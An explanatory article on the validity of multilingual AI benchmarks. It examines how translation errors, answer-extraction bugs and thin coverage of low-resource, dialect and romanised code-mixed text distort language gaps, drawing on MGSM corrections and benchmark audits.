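# Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim in multilingual, code-mixed and low-resource text?

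## What does a benchmark score claim about a model in another language?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their language models (programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text) on the same benchmarks and publish the results. Others read those results as measures of ability, such as how well a model reasons, how much it knows, or how reliably it refuses a dangerous request. The scores also matter outside research. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

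Many of the best-known benchmarks were first written in English. To get a score for Hindi or Estonian, researchers usually translate the English questions, though they sometimes write new ones. They then report the scores side by side on the same scale. If a model scores 80 in English and 70 in Hindi, it may be somewhat worse at the task in Hindi. But the gap could also arise because the translator made mistakes, the scoring program missed correct Hindi answers, or the model had seen the English questions during training. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know the steps that lead from a model's ability to its score.

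### From an ability to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. It describes each benchmark as a chain linking a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. The phenomenon, which psychologists call a construct, is the ability or tendency that the test-makers want to measure. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the expected answer.

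Here is an invented question of that sort in three versions:

- English: *A school orders 250 desks at 600 rupees each. How much does the order cost?*
- Hindi: *एक स्कूल 600 रुपये प्रति डेस्क के हिसाब से 250 डेस्क मँगवाता है। कुल खर्च कितना होगा?*
- Romanised Hindi-English: *School ne 250 desks order kiye, 600 rupees per desk. Total kharcha kitna hoga?*

The last version is an example of code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. Many linguists call this code-switching, which *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) defines as alternation between languages "within a single utterance or discourse". Hindi is the matrix language of the sentence, meaning it supplies the grammatical frame (*ne* marks the subject, *hoga* means "will be"), while English supplies *school*, *desks*, *order* and *total*. The sentence is also romanised,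 with the Hindi words written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, their standard script. Code-mixing and romanisation often occur together, but people also write pure Hindi in Latin letters and English words in Devanagari. Everyday romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, so *kharcha* ("expense") may also appear as *kharchaa* or *khrcha*.

The expected answer is 150,000 in all three versions, and there is room for error at every step on the way to it.

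A translation error can change the correct answer to a benchmark question. Suppose the original question asks for the total cost of 250 desks at 600 rupees each. If the translator drops the word for "each", the Hindi version describes 250 desks for 600 rupees, and the correct answer becomes 600. The answer key still has 150,000, so a model that reads the Hindi perfectly is marked wrong. The code-mixed version has a different problem, because someone has to decide which words to switch and how to spell them, and Hindi speakers may not type that way.

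The next part is the prompt, the full text that the model receives. Test-makers usually add instructions to the item, such as "Respond only with a number", and for a Hindi test they must choose which language to write them in. That choice will raise or lower the score of a model that follows English instructions more reliably than Hindi ones, for reasons unrelated to multiplication. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require a specific output format, and they advise test-makers to measure the ability to follow a format separately.

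After the model replies, the final answer has to be picked out of the reply, a step called answer extraction. If the answer is 150,000, an Indian reader would also accept 1,50,000 (the usual Indian placing of the commas), the same number in Devanagari digits, *डेढ़ लाख* (one and a half lakh, a lakh being 100,000) and "1.5 lakh". A program that deletes commas and takes the last number in the reply handles 150,000 and 1,50,000. From "1.5 lakh" it extracts 1.5, and if it searches only for the digits 0 to 9, it finds nothing in the Devanagari answers. Exact matching is still the usual metric. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use it at least in part and 40.7% use nothing else. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, warn that it works poorly for languages with many word forms or unsettled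 spelling, because valid answers can be written in very different ways. Some benchmarks instead use an LLM judge, a second language model that marks the first one's answers. This removes the problem with commas but introduces the judge's own weaknesses in the language.

The last step is the average, and here the separate errors merge. Let *a* be the share of items that the model really solves, *r* the share of its correct answers that the scoring accepts, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the scoring accepts by mistake. The expected score is

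*S = a·r + (1 − a)·f*

Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark's arithmetic problems in both English and Hindi. If the scoring program accepts no wrong answers but recognises every correct English answer and only seven in eight correct Hindi ones, the model scores 80 in English and 70 in Hindi, even though it is equally good at arithmetic in both. A real ten-point gap in ability, scored perfectly, would produce the same numbers. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual replies, which is why *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges developers to publish results item by item.

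### What makes a score valid

Educational testing faced this problem long before language models existed. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME), the common reference in the United States, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity is thus a property of an interpretation, and it makes no sense to call a dataset valid without saying for what. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) had already argued that the meaning of the score must be valid, and that whether this meaning holds across groups and settings is a continuing empirical question.

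Salaudeen and colleagues apply the idea to AI by separating a measurement from its interpretation and from the claim based on it. "The system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems" is a measurement, "It is proficient in competition algebra" is an interpretation, and "it reasons about mathematics like a human" is a claim about a construct that nobody can observe directly. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. A benchmark that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. A flawed Hindi test, for example, may well show that a model can answer translated school problems in a required format.

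Moving to another language also reopens questions that seemed settled in English. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate disputes about a concept from disputes about the instrument that measures it. Hindi speakers can debate whether the concept of "arithmetic in Hindi" includes lakhs and code-mixed sentences without knowing any programming. Whether the scoring program can read 1,50,000 is a question about the instrument. Wallach and colleagues hold that the meaning of an abstract concept may differ between languages, and that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Translating a benchmark clearly puts it in a new context.

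Messick describes two major threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it should measure. A Hindi arithmetic test made only of translated American school problems, with no lakhs and no romanised questions, would have this fault if it were used to support a claim about the arithmetic questions Hindi speakers ask a chatbot. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something the test isn't meant to measure, which can raise or lower them. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading, so that examinees with limited English appear to know less than they do. His example of irrelevant easiness is a reading passage that some examinees already know well. A close counterpart for language models is contamination, the presence of test items or their translations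 in the training data.

Much of the difficulty in multilingual testing lies in deciding what is irrelevant to a score, which depends on the claim being made. If a Hindi arithmetic test is meant to show whether a model has learned to multiply and plan steps, poor Hindi lowers the score for an irrelevant reason. But a school in Uttar Pradesh choosing a tutoring program needs the test to measure Hindi reading too, since a model that misreads the question is no use to the pupils. Messick similarly notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of "mathematical power". The failure to parse 1,50,000 is a fault under either claim, because the model's answer was right.

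There is good evidence that real benchmark scores are affected by features other than the concept the benchmark is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The study appears to have left out tests in non-Latin scripts, so it does not measure how strong these effects are in Hindi or Amharic. It does show that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures, even where data are plentiful. Of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

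### Three claims from one number

Suppose the model above, which scores 80 in English and 70 in Hindi, is compared with another model that scores 61 in Hindi. People will use the 70 to say that the first model can do arithmetic in Hindi, that it does arithmetic worse in Hindi than in English, and that it does better than the second model in Hindi. These are different claims, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

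**The model can do the task in Hindi.** This claim needs no English score. It needs items that represent the arithmetic in question, a correct key, scoring that accepts every valid answer, and some assurance that the model had not seen the items before. If the only fault is that the scoring program rejects some correct answers, a score of 70 is an underestimate, and it still supports the claim that the model solves at least 70% of such items. Leaked items inflate the score, so a high score is then weak evidence for the claim. Good results on English arithmetic and Hindi translation do not establish that the model can do arithmetic in Hindi until somebody tests the two together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses the general problem of what justifies combining two benchmark claims.

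**The model does worse in Hindi than in English.** This claim requires both scores to mean the same thing, so faults that one could tolerate in a single score become serious if they affect one language more than the other. Using the same questions, instructions and scoring program in both languages does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which deals with comparisons between attacks on AI systems, sets out the principle that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. In the desk question, using one extraction program for both languages gives Hindi seven-eighths of the credit it deserves. Using two programs, each checked against human markers in its own language, would be fairer. The comparison needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that equal ability yields equal expected scores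 in every language compared.

**The model beats its rival in Hindi.** This claim can hold even when the scoring is faulty, as long as the fault affects both models equally. If the scoring program accepts seven in eight correct answers from each model, abilities of 80% and 70% become scores of 70 and 61, and the order is still right. But the order can change if the fault affects one model more. If the stronger model tends to write "1.5 lakh", the program might accept only 80% of its correct answers while accepting all of its rival's, which are in plain digits. The scores are then 64 and 70, and the weaker model wins. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 200 items, a score of 70% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

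A ranking also depends on which Hindi test one uses, and such a choice can have a large effect. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and again on tests that local authors had written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement ranged from 0.89, where the local test covered curriculum material like that in MMLU, to 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. Leaving ties aside, 0.51 means that the two tests order about a quarter of model pairs differently. The Swedish test was also the only one with free written answers, so local content may not fully explain the lower agreement.

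### Little data does not mean few speakers

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Labelled data are texts that people have marked with the answers a program should learn, such as the sentiment of a review. The usual classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes. They counted the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text.

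| Class | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee, Greenlandic |
| 2 | A small amount of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
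| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean, Dutch |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Classes 0 to 2 together contain 2,432 languages with about 2.3 billion speakers, nearly as many speakers as the seven languages in the top class. Amharic, with 22 million speakers, is in class 2 alongside Irish and Maltese. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger has some 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues of labelled data, compared with 5,500 articles and two entries for the smaller. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts languages by number of speakers and by vitality, from institutional use down to extinction, and is the better guide to whether a language is small or endangered.

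Uppadhyay and colleagues still apply the classes to current benchmarks, but the counts are from 2020 and Wikipedia is a rough stand-in for the text that models now train on. The classes also describe whole languages, not the different ways of writing or speaking them. A dialect, the variety of a language used in a region or social group, may differ from the standard in vocabulary and grammar and have no settled spelling, yet data counts often include its texts under the standard language. The line between a dialect and a language is partly a matter of convention. Bhojpuri, for example, has its own row in the classification, although many people regard it as a dialect of Hindi. The same problem affects the romanised desk question, because Hindi Wikipedia is in Devanagari and a count of its pages gives little idea of how much romanised, English-mixed Hindi a model has trained on.

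## Which languages and ways of writing are tested?

Most of what is known about the coverage of multilingual tests comes from two reviews of very different sizes. Uppadhyay and colleagues, who work mainly at Microsoft Research India, audited 51 public benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Many of these are suites that bundle older datasets, and the same dataset can appear in several suites, so the researchers separated the suites into their component datasets. They found 242 distinct datasets in 219 languages. These make up about 2,400 dataset-language pairs, where a dataset with Hindi and Swahili versions counts as two pairs. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details of each dataset from its paper, and people then checked the entries.

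In a broader survey, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to filter abstracts of language technology papers from 2021 to 2024, then manually reviewed what remained. They kept 2,024 papers that present labelled test data in languages other than English.

Neither collection is a random sample of all tests, and this affects which languages appear most often. In the audit, Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic are among the most tested languages. In the larger review, English is the most tested, although Wu and colleagues had set out to exclude English benchmarks. Chinese, Spanish, French and German are also near the top. Part of the difference probably comes from the audit's choice of benchmarks, since 15 of the 51 are for Indian languages and several more are for African ones.

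### Many languages, few kinds of task

Of the 219 languages in the audit, 65% belong to classes 0 and 1 of the classification by Joshi and colleagues, the two with the least data. But the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in only one to three of the 15 task categories, while the ten languages that the audit places in class 5 have tests in a median of 14.

A chart in the April 2026 draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues breaks the pairs down by kind of task. Some of its rows, in per cent of each class's pairs:

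| Kind of task | Class 5 | Class 4 | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 29 |
| Sentiment and other classification | 8 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 11 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Following instructions | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Coding | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety and toxicity | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
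| *Number of pairs* | *359* | *427* | *470* | *344* | *638* | *177* |

In class 0, translation and classification make up more than half of the pairs. Good scores there would show that a model can translate sentences and label reviews, but they would be weak evidence that it can do arithmetic, such as working out the price of 250 desks, and weaker evidence still that it refuses dangerous requests. Wu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their collection, where 66.5% of the papers test only tasks such as choosing a label and 23.5% test only writing text. Yet writing made up 30 to 45% of the requests they examined in each of six major languages on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

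The number of safety tests is uncertain. Uppadhyay and colleagues report roughly 25 pairs in total, but the percentages in their chart imply about 100, with about 25 in class 5 alone. They may have given the class 5 figure as the total by mistake. Either way, the languages with the least data have very few safety tests. Going by the chart, classes 0 and 1 together have about eight safety pairs for some 140 languages.

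The audit's figures for how many languages depend on a single test are also inconsistent. The revised version gives 36% in its abstract and "48 of 219 languages (37%)" in its text, but 48 is only 22% of 219. In the April draft, the chart shows 48 languages that appear in only one *dataset*, and the text reports 82 languages, or 37%, that appear in only one *benchmark*. Both can be true, because a language may appear in several datasets from the same benchmark. Most likely, 22% of the languages depend on one dataset and 37% on one benchmark, and the revised version combined the dataset count with the benchmark percentage.

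When a language has only one dataset, nobody can check a surprising score against a second test. Hindi has several datasets, so if a translator drops the word for "each" from a question in one of them, results on the others may at least raise suspicion.

Coverage also varies widely by region. The audit includes 62 languages of Sub-Saharan Africa, 45 of Europe and 43 of South Asia, but only 14 of the Americas, 9 of Central Asia and 2 of Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400 languages. Regional projects account for much of this variation. For instance, most of the audit's 39 Atlantic-Congo languages come from benchmarks built for Africa. A count of languages therefore partly reflects where such projects have found people and money.

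### How much of the material is translated?

Uppadhyay and colleagues classify 56% of the dataset-language pairs as translated from English, 36% as native and 8% as partly adapted. In contrast, Wu and colleagues report that 61.4% of their benchmarks involve no translation. Human translators produced 13.2% of the benchmarks, Google Translate 8.8%, OpenAI's GPT models 5.0% and other tools smaller shares.

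The two reviews disagree mainly because they count different things. Wu and colleagues count tests, or the papers that present them, while the audit's headline figure counts pairs of a test and a language. Suppose a collection has one test translated into 100 languages and nine tests that native speakers wrote, each in a single language. Nine of the ten tests are native, but 100 of the 109 test-language pairs, or 92%, are translations.

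The audit's appendix also counts by dataset, which allows a check on this explanation. Of the 242 datasets, 53% are original, 35% are translations from English, and the rest are adaptations or mixtures. This is much closer to the figure of Wu and colleagues, even though the underlying material is the same. Dividing the number of dataset-language pairs by the number of datasets suggests that a translated dataset covers about 16 languages on average and a native one about 7, assuming the labels used in the two counts match.

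The reviews also cover different material. Wu and colleagues left out machine translation datasets, which the audit includes. They included tests in a single language, which are often native, while most of the audit's benchmarks cover several languages. Belebele, a reading test with parallel versions in 122 language variants, could add 122 pairs to the audit but would count as one of two thousand benchmarks in the larger review.

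Researchers mostly build non-English tests from text in the language itself, and the count by Wu and colleagues is the better guide to that practice. The pairs are more useful for seeing what a model's scores in 50 languages are based on, because such broad comparisons use the tests that exist in many languages, and those are mostly translations.

The languages with the least data also have the smallest share of native tests. In the audit, about 40% of the pairs in class 5 (the most data) are native, compared with about 20% in class 0 (the least). Europe and East Asia rely most on translation, and Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest native share. However, Uppadhyay and colleagues list IrokoBench, a suite for African languages, as native, although its arithmetic part, AfriMGSM, consists of translated GSM8K problems. If the regional totals use the same label, they overstate how much African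 material is native.

Readers also can't learn much from the word "native" about who wrote the questions. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks report the annotators' backgrounds, such as their origin or education, and 17 disclose what annotators were paid. Where the creators are known, they are mostly researchers. A Hindi test written by university staff in Delhi and one written by health workers in rural Bihar would both count as native, though the two groups would probably write differently.

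### Dialects, mixed sentences and romanised text

Neither review has a category for the romanised Hindi-English version of the desk question. Uppadhyay and colleagues assigned each language one primary script, taken from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages. Their data therefore lists Hindi under Devanagari, and a test in romanised Hindi would add to the Devanagari count. They also have no category for mixed sentences or irregular spelling. Their figure of 118 languages in Latin script is based on standard writing systems and does not measure how people type.

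As a rough estimate from titles and task categories, one of the 51 benchmarks on their list, INDIC-DIALECT, is devoted to dialects, and none is devoted to code-mixed, romanised or misspelt text. The true amount of such writing must be somewhat larger, since a suite may contain it without mentioning it in its title or task category. MMTEB, the first suite on the list, has 550 tasks, and Belebele's 122 "language variants" are not all separate languages. Still, the list shows that general multilingual suites rarely test these ways of writing separately. A model's average on such a suite could be the same whether it handled romanised Hindi well or badly.

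Wu and colleagues found that 17.0% of their benchmarks draw on news, 13.3% on social media and 9.6% on Wikipedia. News and Wikipedia mostly follow standard spelling, while dialect, language mixing and improvised romanisation are probably more common on social media. So research does include some informal writing. But text classification was the most common task in every year they studied, and many of the social media posts probably test whether a program can label a message as positive or hateful. That would not show whether a model can reason, or behave safely, when a person types to it in the same way.

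How much this matters depends on how often people write to chatbots like that. Leaving romanised text out of a Hindi benchmark would do little harm to most claims about Hindi users if one Hindi message in a thousand were romanised, but if half were, the benchmark would miss half of what it is supposed to represent. The frequency can't be determined from the Chatbot Arena data, because Wu and colleagues sorted the requests by purpose, and the six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian) are all rich in data. A useful count would record each message's script, its language or languages, and whether the spelling is standard. Automatic language detection is a poor substitute if it gives every message a single label, because it then misses mixed sentences and may label romanised Hindi as another language.

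According to slides on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, coverage of dialects is very limited, and it is unclear how models would perform "in the wild" outside English. Part of the difficulty is that people's everyday writing is poorly documented. Presenting a score on standard Devanagari text as a score for Hindi speakers assumes that they type in standard Devanagari, which neither review supports.

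### What developers report

Even when a test exists, developers may not use it or may not publish the results. Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts that accompanied 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and eight are closed. The researchers asked five yes-or-no questions about each release: whether it discloses the mix of languages in the training data, reports any multilingual test, lists the languages tested, names a method for detecting contamination, and gives the results of that method.

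Eight of the 23 releases (35%) report no multilingual dataset, and 20 (87%) don't analyze contamination. The average score is 1.87 out of five, with open-weight models averaging 2.47 and closed models 0.75. The tested languages are listed in 73% of the open-weight releases but only one of the eight closed ones (12%). No closed release discloses the languages in its training data.

Even developers who report multilingual results seldom use the same datasets. The most frequently cited are INCLUDE (knowledge questions), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (the multilingual version of GSM8K), and each appears in just 4 of the 23 reports. In a grid of models against datasets, 93% of the cells are empty. A reader comparing two models in Tamil or Yoruba will often find no test with published results for both. The tests that Uppadhyay and colleagues regard as most faithful to local content, such as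 MILU for Indian languages and TUMLU for Turkic ones, hardly appear in the reports.

Kimi K2.5's developers describe it as "very English centric", so users at least know what to expect. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained its model on 22 Indian languages, but its published evaluation seems to centre on its own new benchmark, graded by an LLM judge, with no results on widely used tests. The Aya models rank best on openness, with reported tests in 23 to 70 languages, depending on the model.

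Multilingual safety results are even scarcer. Only four of the 23 releases report them: Tiny Aya, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Command A. The other 19 report safety tests only in English or none at all. Their developers may have run tests in other languages without publishing them, but outsiders have no results to check.

The five questions are coarse. A release with one test in French earns the same point for multilingual testing as a release with tests in 70 languages. The scoring also ignores results, so it cannot show how far any model falls below its own English score. A company may also publish a benchmark separately from its models, as OpenAI did with IndQA, which covers 12 languages and 10 subject areas including law and health, according to IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* The newest releases that the audit names date from early 2026, so its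 figures are best read as describing reporting up to about that time.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One concerns evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs. The other is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

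The Sunday Guardian reported that, under the multilingual pledge, the companies will work together to evaluate AI systems across languages and cultures, and will develop tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages and regions. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed this as the first commitment of its kind but stressed that it is not binding. They worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise, and they want companies to publish detailed results periodically and let independent researchers run their own tests. Their concern is reasonable given the audit. A company could honour the pledge as reported by translating one more English test into Hindi, and outsiders would learn little about how its model handles the language.

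Some of the signatories have projects that fit the pledge, but these are weak evidence that anyone has carried it out. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, presents an evaluation of language models in 11 Indian languages that Microsoft, the data company Karya and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project built with local communities. The project had already produced a paper in 2025, before the summit, so Microsoft cannot have begun it in response to the pledge. Karya's *LLM evaluation for Microsoft* mentions a partnership with Anthropic to evaluate conversational AI in real Indian settings, which is close to what the pledge describes. But the page is undated, and a partnership alone does not show what the two companies tested or found.

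Stronger evidence would be a model release after February 2026 in which a signatory names the languages it tested, reports their scores next to the English ones, and includes native tests for languages that now have few. Such a release could be compared with the audit, which lists GPT and BharatGen among the models with sparse multilingual evidence and raises similar doubts about Sarvam. The developers of all three have signed.

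## How much of a language gap comes from bad translation and scoring?

MGSM is the best-documented case of a faulty test widening the gap between languages. It is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues took from GSM8K in 2022. Professional translators put the problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Every answer is a whole number, which should make marking easy. Because the problems are meant to be identical in every language, researchers have used differences in MGSM scores to measure how well mathematical skill carries over from English.

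In the Google study *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested that reading with 11 models. They ran each model once, using the prompts and scoring program from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning benchmarks. Every model scored above 94% in English and lower in each of the other ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French. A shortage of training data could hardly explain why it did so much worse in French than in Swahili, so Peter and colleagues examined the questions and the replies.

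### How the marking program misread correct answers

The prompt instructs the model to reason first, then give its answer on the last line after a keyword, such as *Answer* in English or *Réponse* in French. Kaggle's program discards everything before the keyword, deletes commas and takes the last number. It treats a point as a decimal point and strips trailing zeros from decimals.

Removing commas correctly turns an English reply of "2,000" into 2000, but the program can mark a correct answer wrong when it uses another number format. A model writing in French may write "2.000", which the program reads as a decimal and reduces to 2 by stripping the zeros. If the model writes "2 000" with a space, the program takes only the last group, 000. If it writes a price as "18,00", the program removes the comma and gets 1800.

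Peter and colleagues wrote a more lenient program. It takes the last run of digits, points, commas and spaces in the reply, drops two final zeros if they follow a point or comma, and removes any remaining punctuation and spaces, so "2.000" becomes 2000 and "18,00" becomes 18. This change alone raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%.

The new program is safe to use on MGSM only because every answer there is a whole number. It would turn 12.5 into 125 and "1.5 lakh" into 15. Peter and colleagues do not claim that it works generally, and they say that anyone applying it to a new task should revise it.

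The largest scoring error was in Bengali. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, which Kaggle's program did not convert. The new program converted them to the digits 0 to 9, which raised the model's score from 45.2% to 86.4%, and corrections to the questions raised it to 91.2%. The share of correct answers that the original program accepted, *r*, was therefore about 0.52. Correcting the questions alone would not have revealed this error, because the model scored 44.0% with the corrected questions and the old program, slightly below the original 45.2%.

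The number of points a model lost to bad marking also depended on how it wrote its numbers. In French, the new program added 10.0 points for GPT-5, 8.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for either DeepSeek model. This changed the order of the models. Gemma 3 27B beat GPT-5 in French by 86.8% to 80.0% under the old program, but both scored 90.0% under the new one. The original scores were therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for French users, because they reflected how each model punctuated numbers as well as its arithmetic.

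### Mistakes in the questions

In one MGSM problem, a glass costs $5, but "every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version has *jedes weitere Glas*, which means "each additional glass". For 16 glasses, the English total is $64, because eight cost $5 and eight cost $3. The German total is $50, because only the first costs $5 and the other 15 cost $3. A model that understands the German correctly is marked wrong because the answer key follows the English.

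Peter and colleagues found other German errors of this kind. A question about how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts became a question about how many are. An instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar became an instruction to round them up, and an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon now cost "5 times less". Professional translators produced these versions, so human translation does not guarantee a correct item.

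Some of the English questions were faulty too. In one, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the expected answer is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien, which is a different amount. Another asks how long it takes to peel and cut some potatoes without specifying seconds or minutes. Several use phrases like "2 times more", which can mean double or triple. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions (8.8%), along with the translations.

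The gap between GPT-5's English and French scores was 17.6 points at first. Better marking cut it to 7.6. Correcting the questions then raised the French score from 90.0% to 98.4% and the English score from 97.6% to 99.6%, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

Errors in the questions lowered the models' scores more evenly than errors in the marking did. With the new marking program in place, correcting the French questions raised the scores of all 11 models by between 7.2 and 10.0 points. Nearly any model that reads a question properly will answer incorrectly if the question contains wrong facts, whatever number format the model uses.

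### What remains after the corrections

Peter and colleagues conclude that the language gap on MGSM mostly disappears. For the strongest models they tested, this is what the corrected scores show. The difference between the best and worst of the 11 languages is 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and English is not the top language for any of them. Several smaller models still have a considerable gap, as these differences between English and another language show (in percentage points):

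| Model and language | Original test | New marking | New marking and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

GPT OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected test. Flaws in the Swahili questions are unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because GPT-5 solves 98.4% of them. Translation and marking errors explain less than a fifth of GPT OSS 20B's original gap, and the rest looks like a real weakness in Swahili. Correcting the same errors removes nearly all of another model's gap.

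The way Peter and colleagues corrected translations is also a reason to be cautious about the strong models' near-perfect scores. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate the questions that most strong models failed in translation, but did not have bilingual readers check every question. Gemini then checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts, and the models tried the question again. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process, or reworded the English original if they thought it was ambiguous.

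A procedure like this mostly finds errors that lower scores. One German translation has Thursday where the English has Tuesday, but most models guessed what was meant and answered correctly, so the researchers noticed the mistake only by reading the question themselves. The procedure could also remove real difficulty. If strong models failed a Telugu question because its grammar was hard for them, a simpler translation would let them pass, and the corrected test would hide that weakness.

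The published figures give a rough check on how much this matters, because the new marking program did not depend on which questions the models failed. GPT-5's average gap to English across the ten languages was 5.4 points on the original test, 3.9 with the new marking, and 0.4 with the new questions as well. French and Bengali had the most striking marking problems. In most of the other languages, the strong models' gap closed mainly because of the new questions, which are open to this objection.

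The objection probably doesn't overturn the result, since anyone who knows both languages can see that "each additional glass" is a mistranslation of "every second glass". But it makes the final 0.4 points less informative than they look. A stronger test would have bilingual readers check all 250 questions without knowing which ones the models had failed. Peter and colleagues agree that a full manual check would probably give the best quality, but chose their method because it is cheaper and can be used on larger tests. Their method requires models that already do well in the language, which many languages don't have.

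The corrected test is also too easy for the best models. When MGSM appeared in 2022, Google's PaLM 540B averaged 55% on it, whereas the leading models of late 2025 solve nearly every problem in all 11 languages. A model could therefore reason less well in Telugu than in English and still score about the same in both. The problems have also been public for years, so models may have trained on them. Peter and colleagues note that harder benchmarks might still reveal large gaps.

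Scores on the corrected test, MGSM-Rev2, are not comparable with scores on the original MGSM. A score on either test means little unless the developer states which scoring program produced it. Machine translation researchers had the same problem with differing scoring scripts and solved it by agreeing on shared tools.

### Machine translation in 20 European languages

MGSM is small, and people translated it. Software translated many larger tests, and people may never have read most of the items. For example, EU20 consists of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 official languages of the European Union: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

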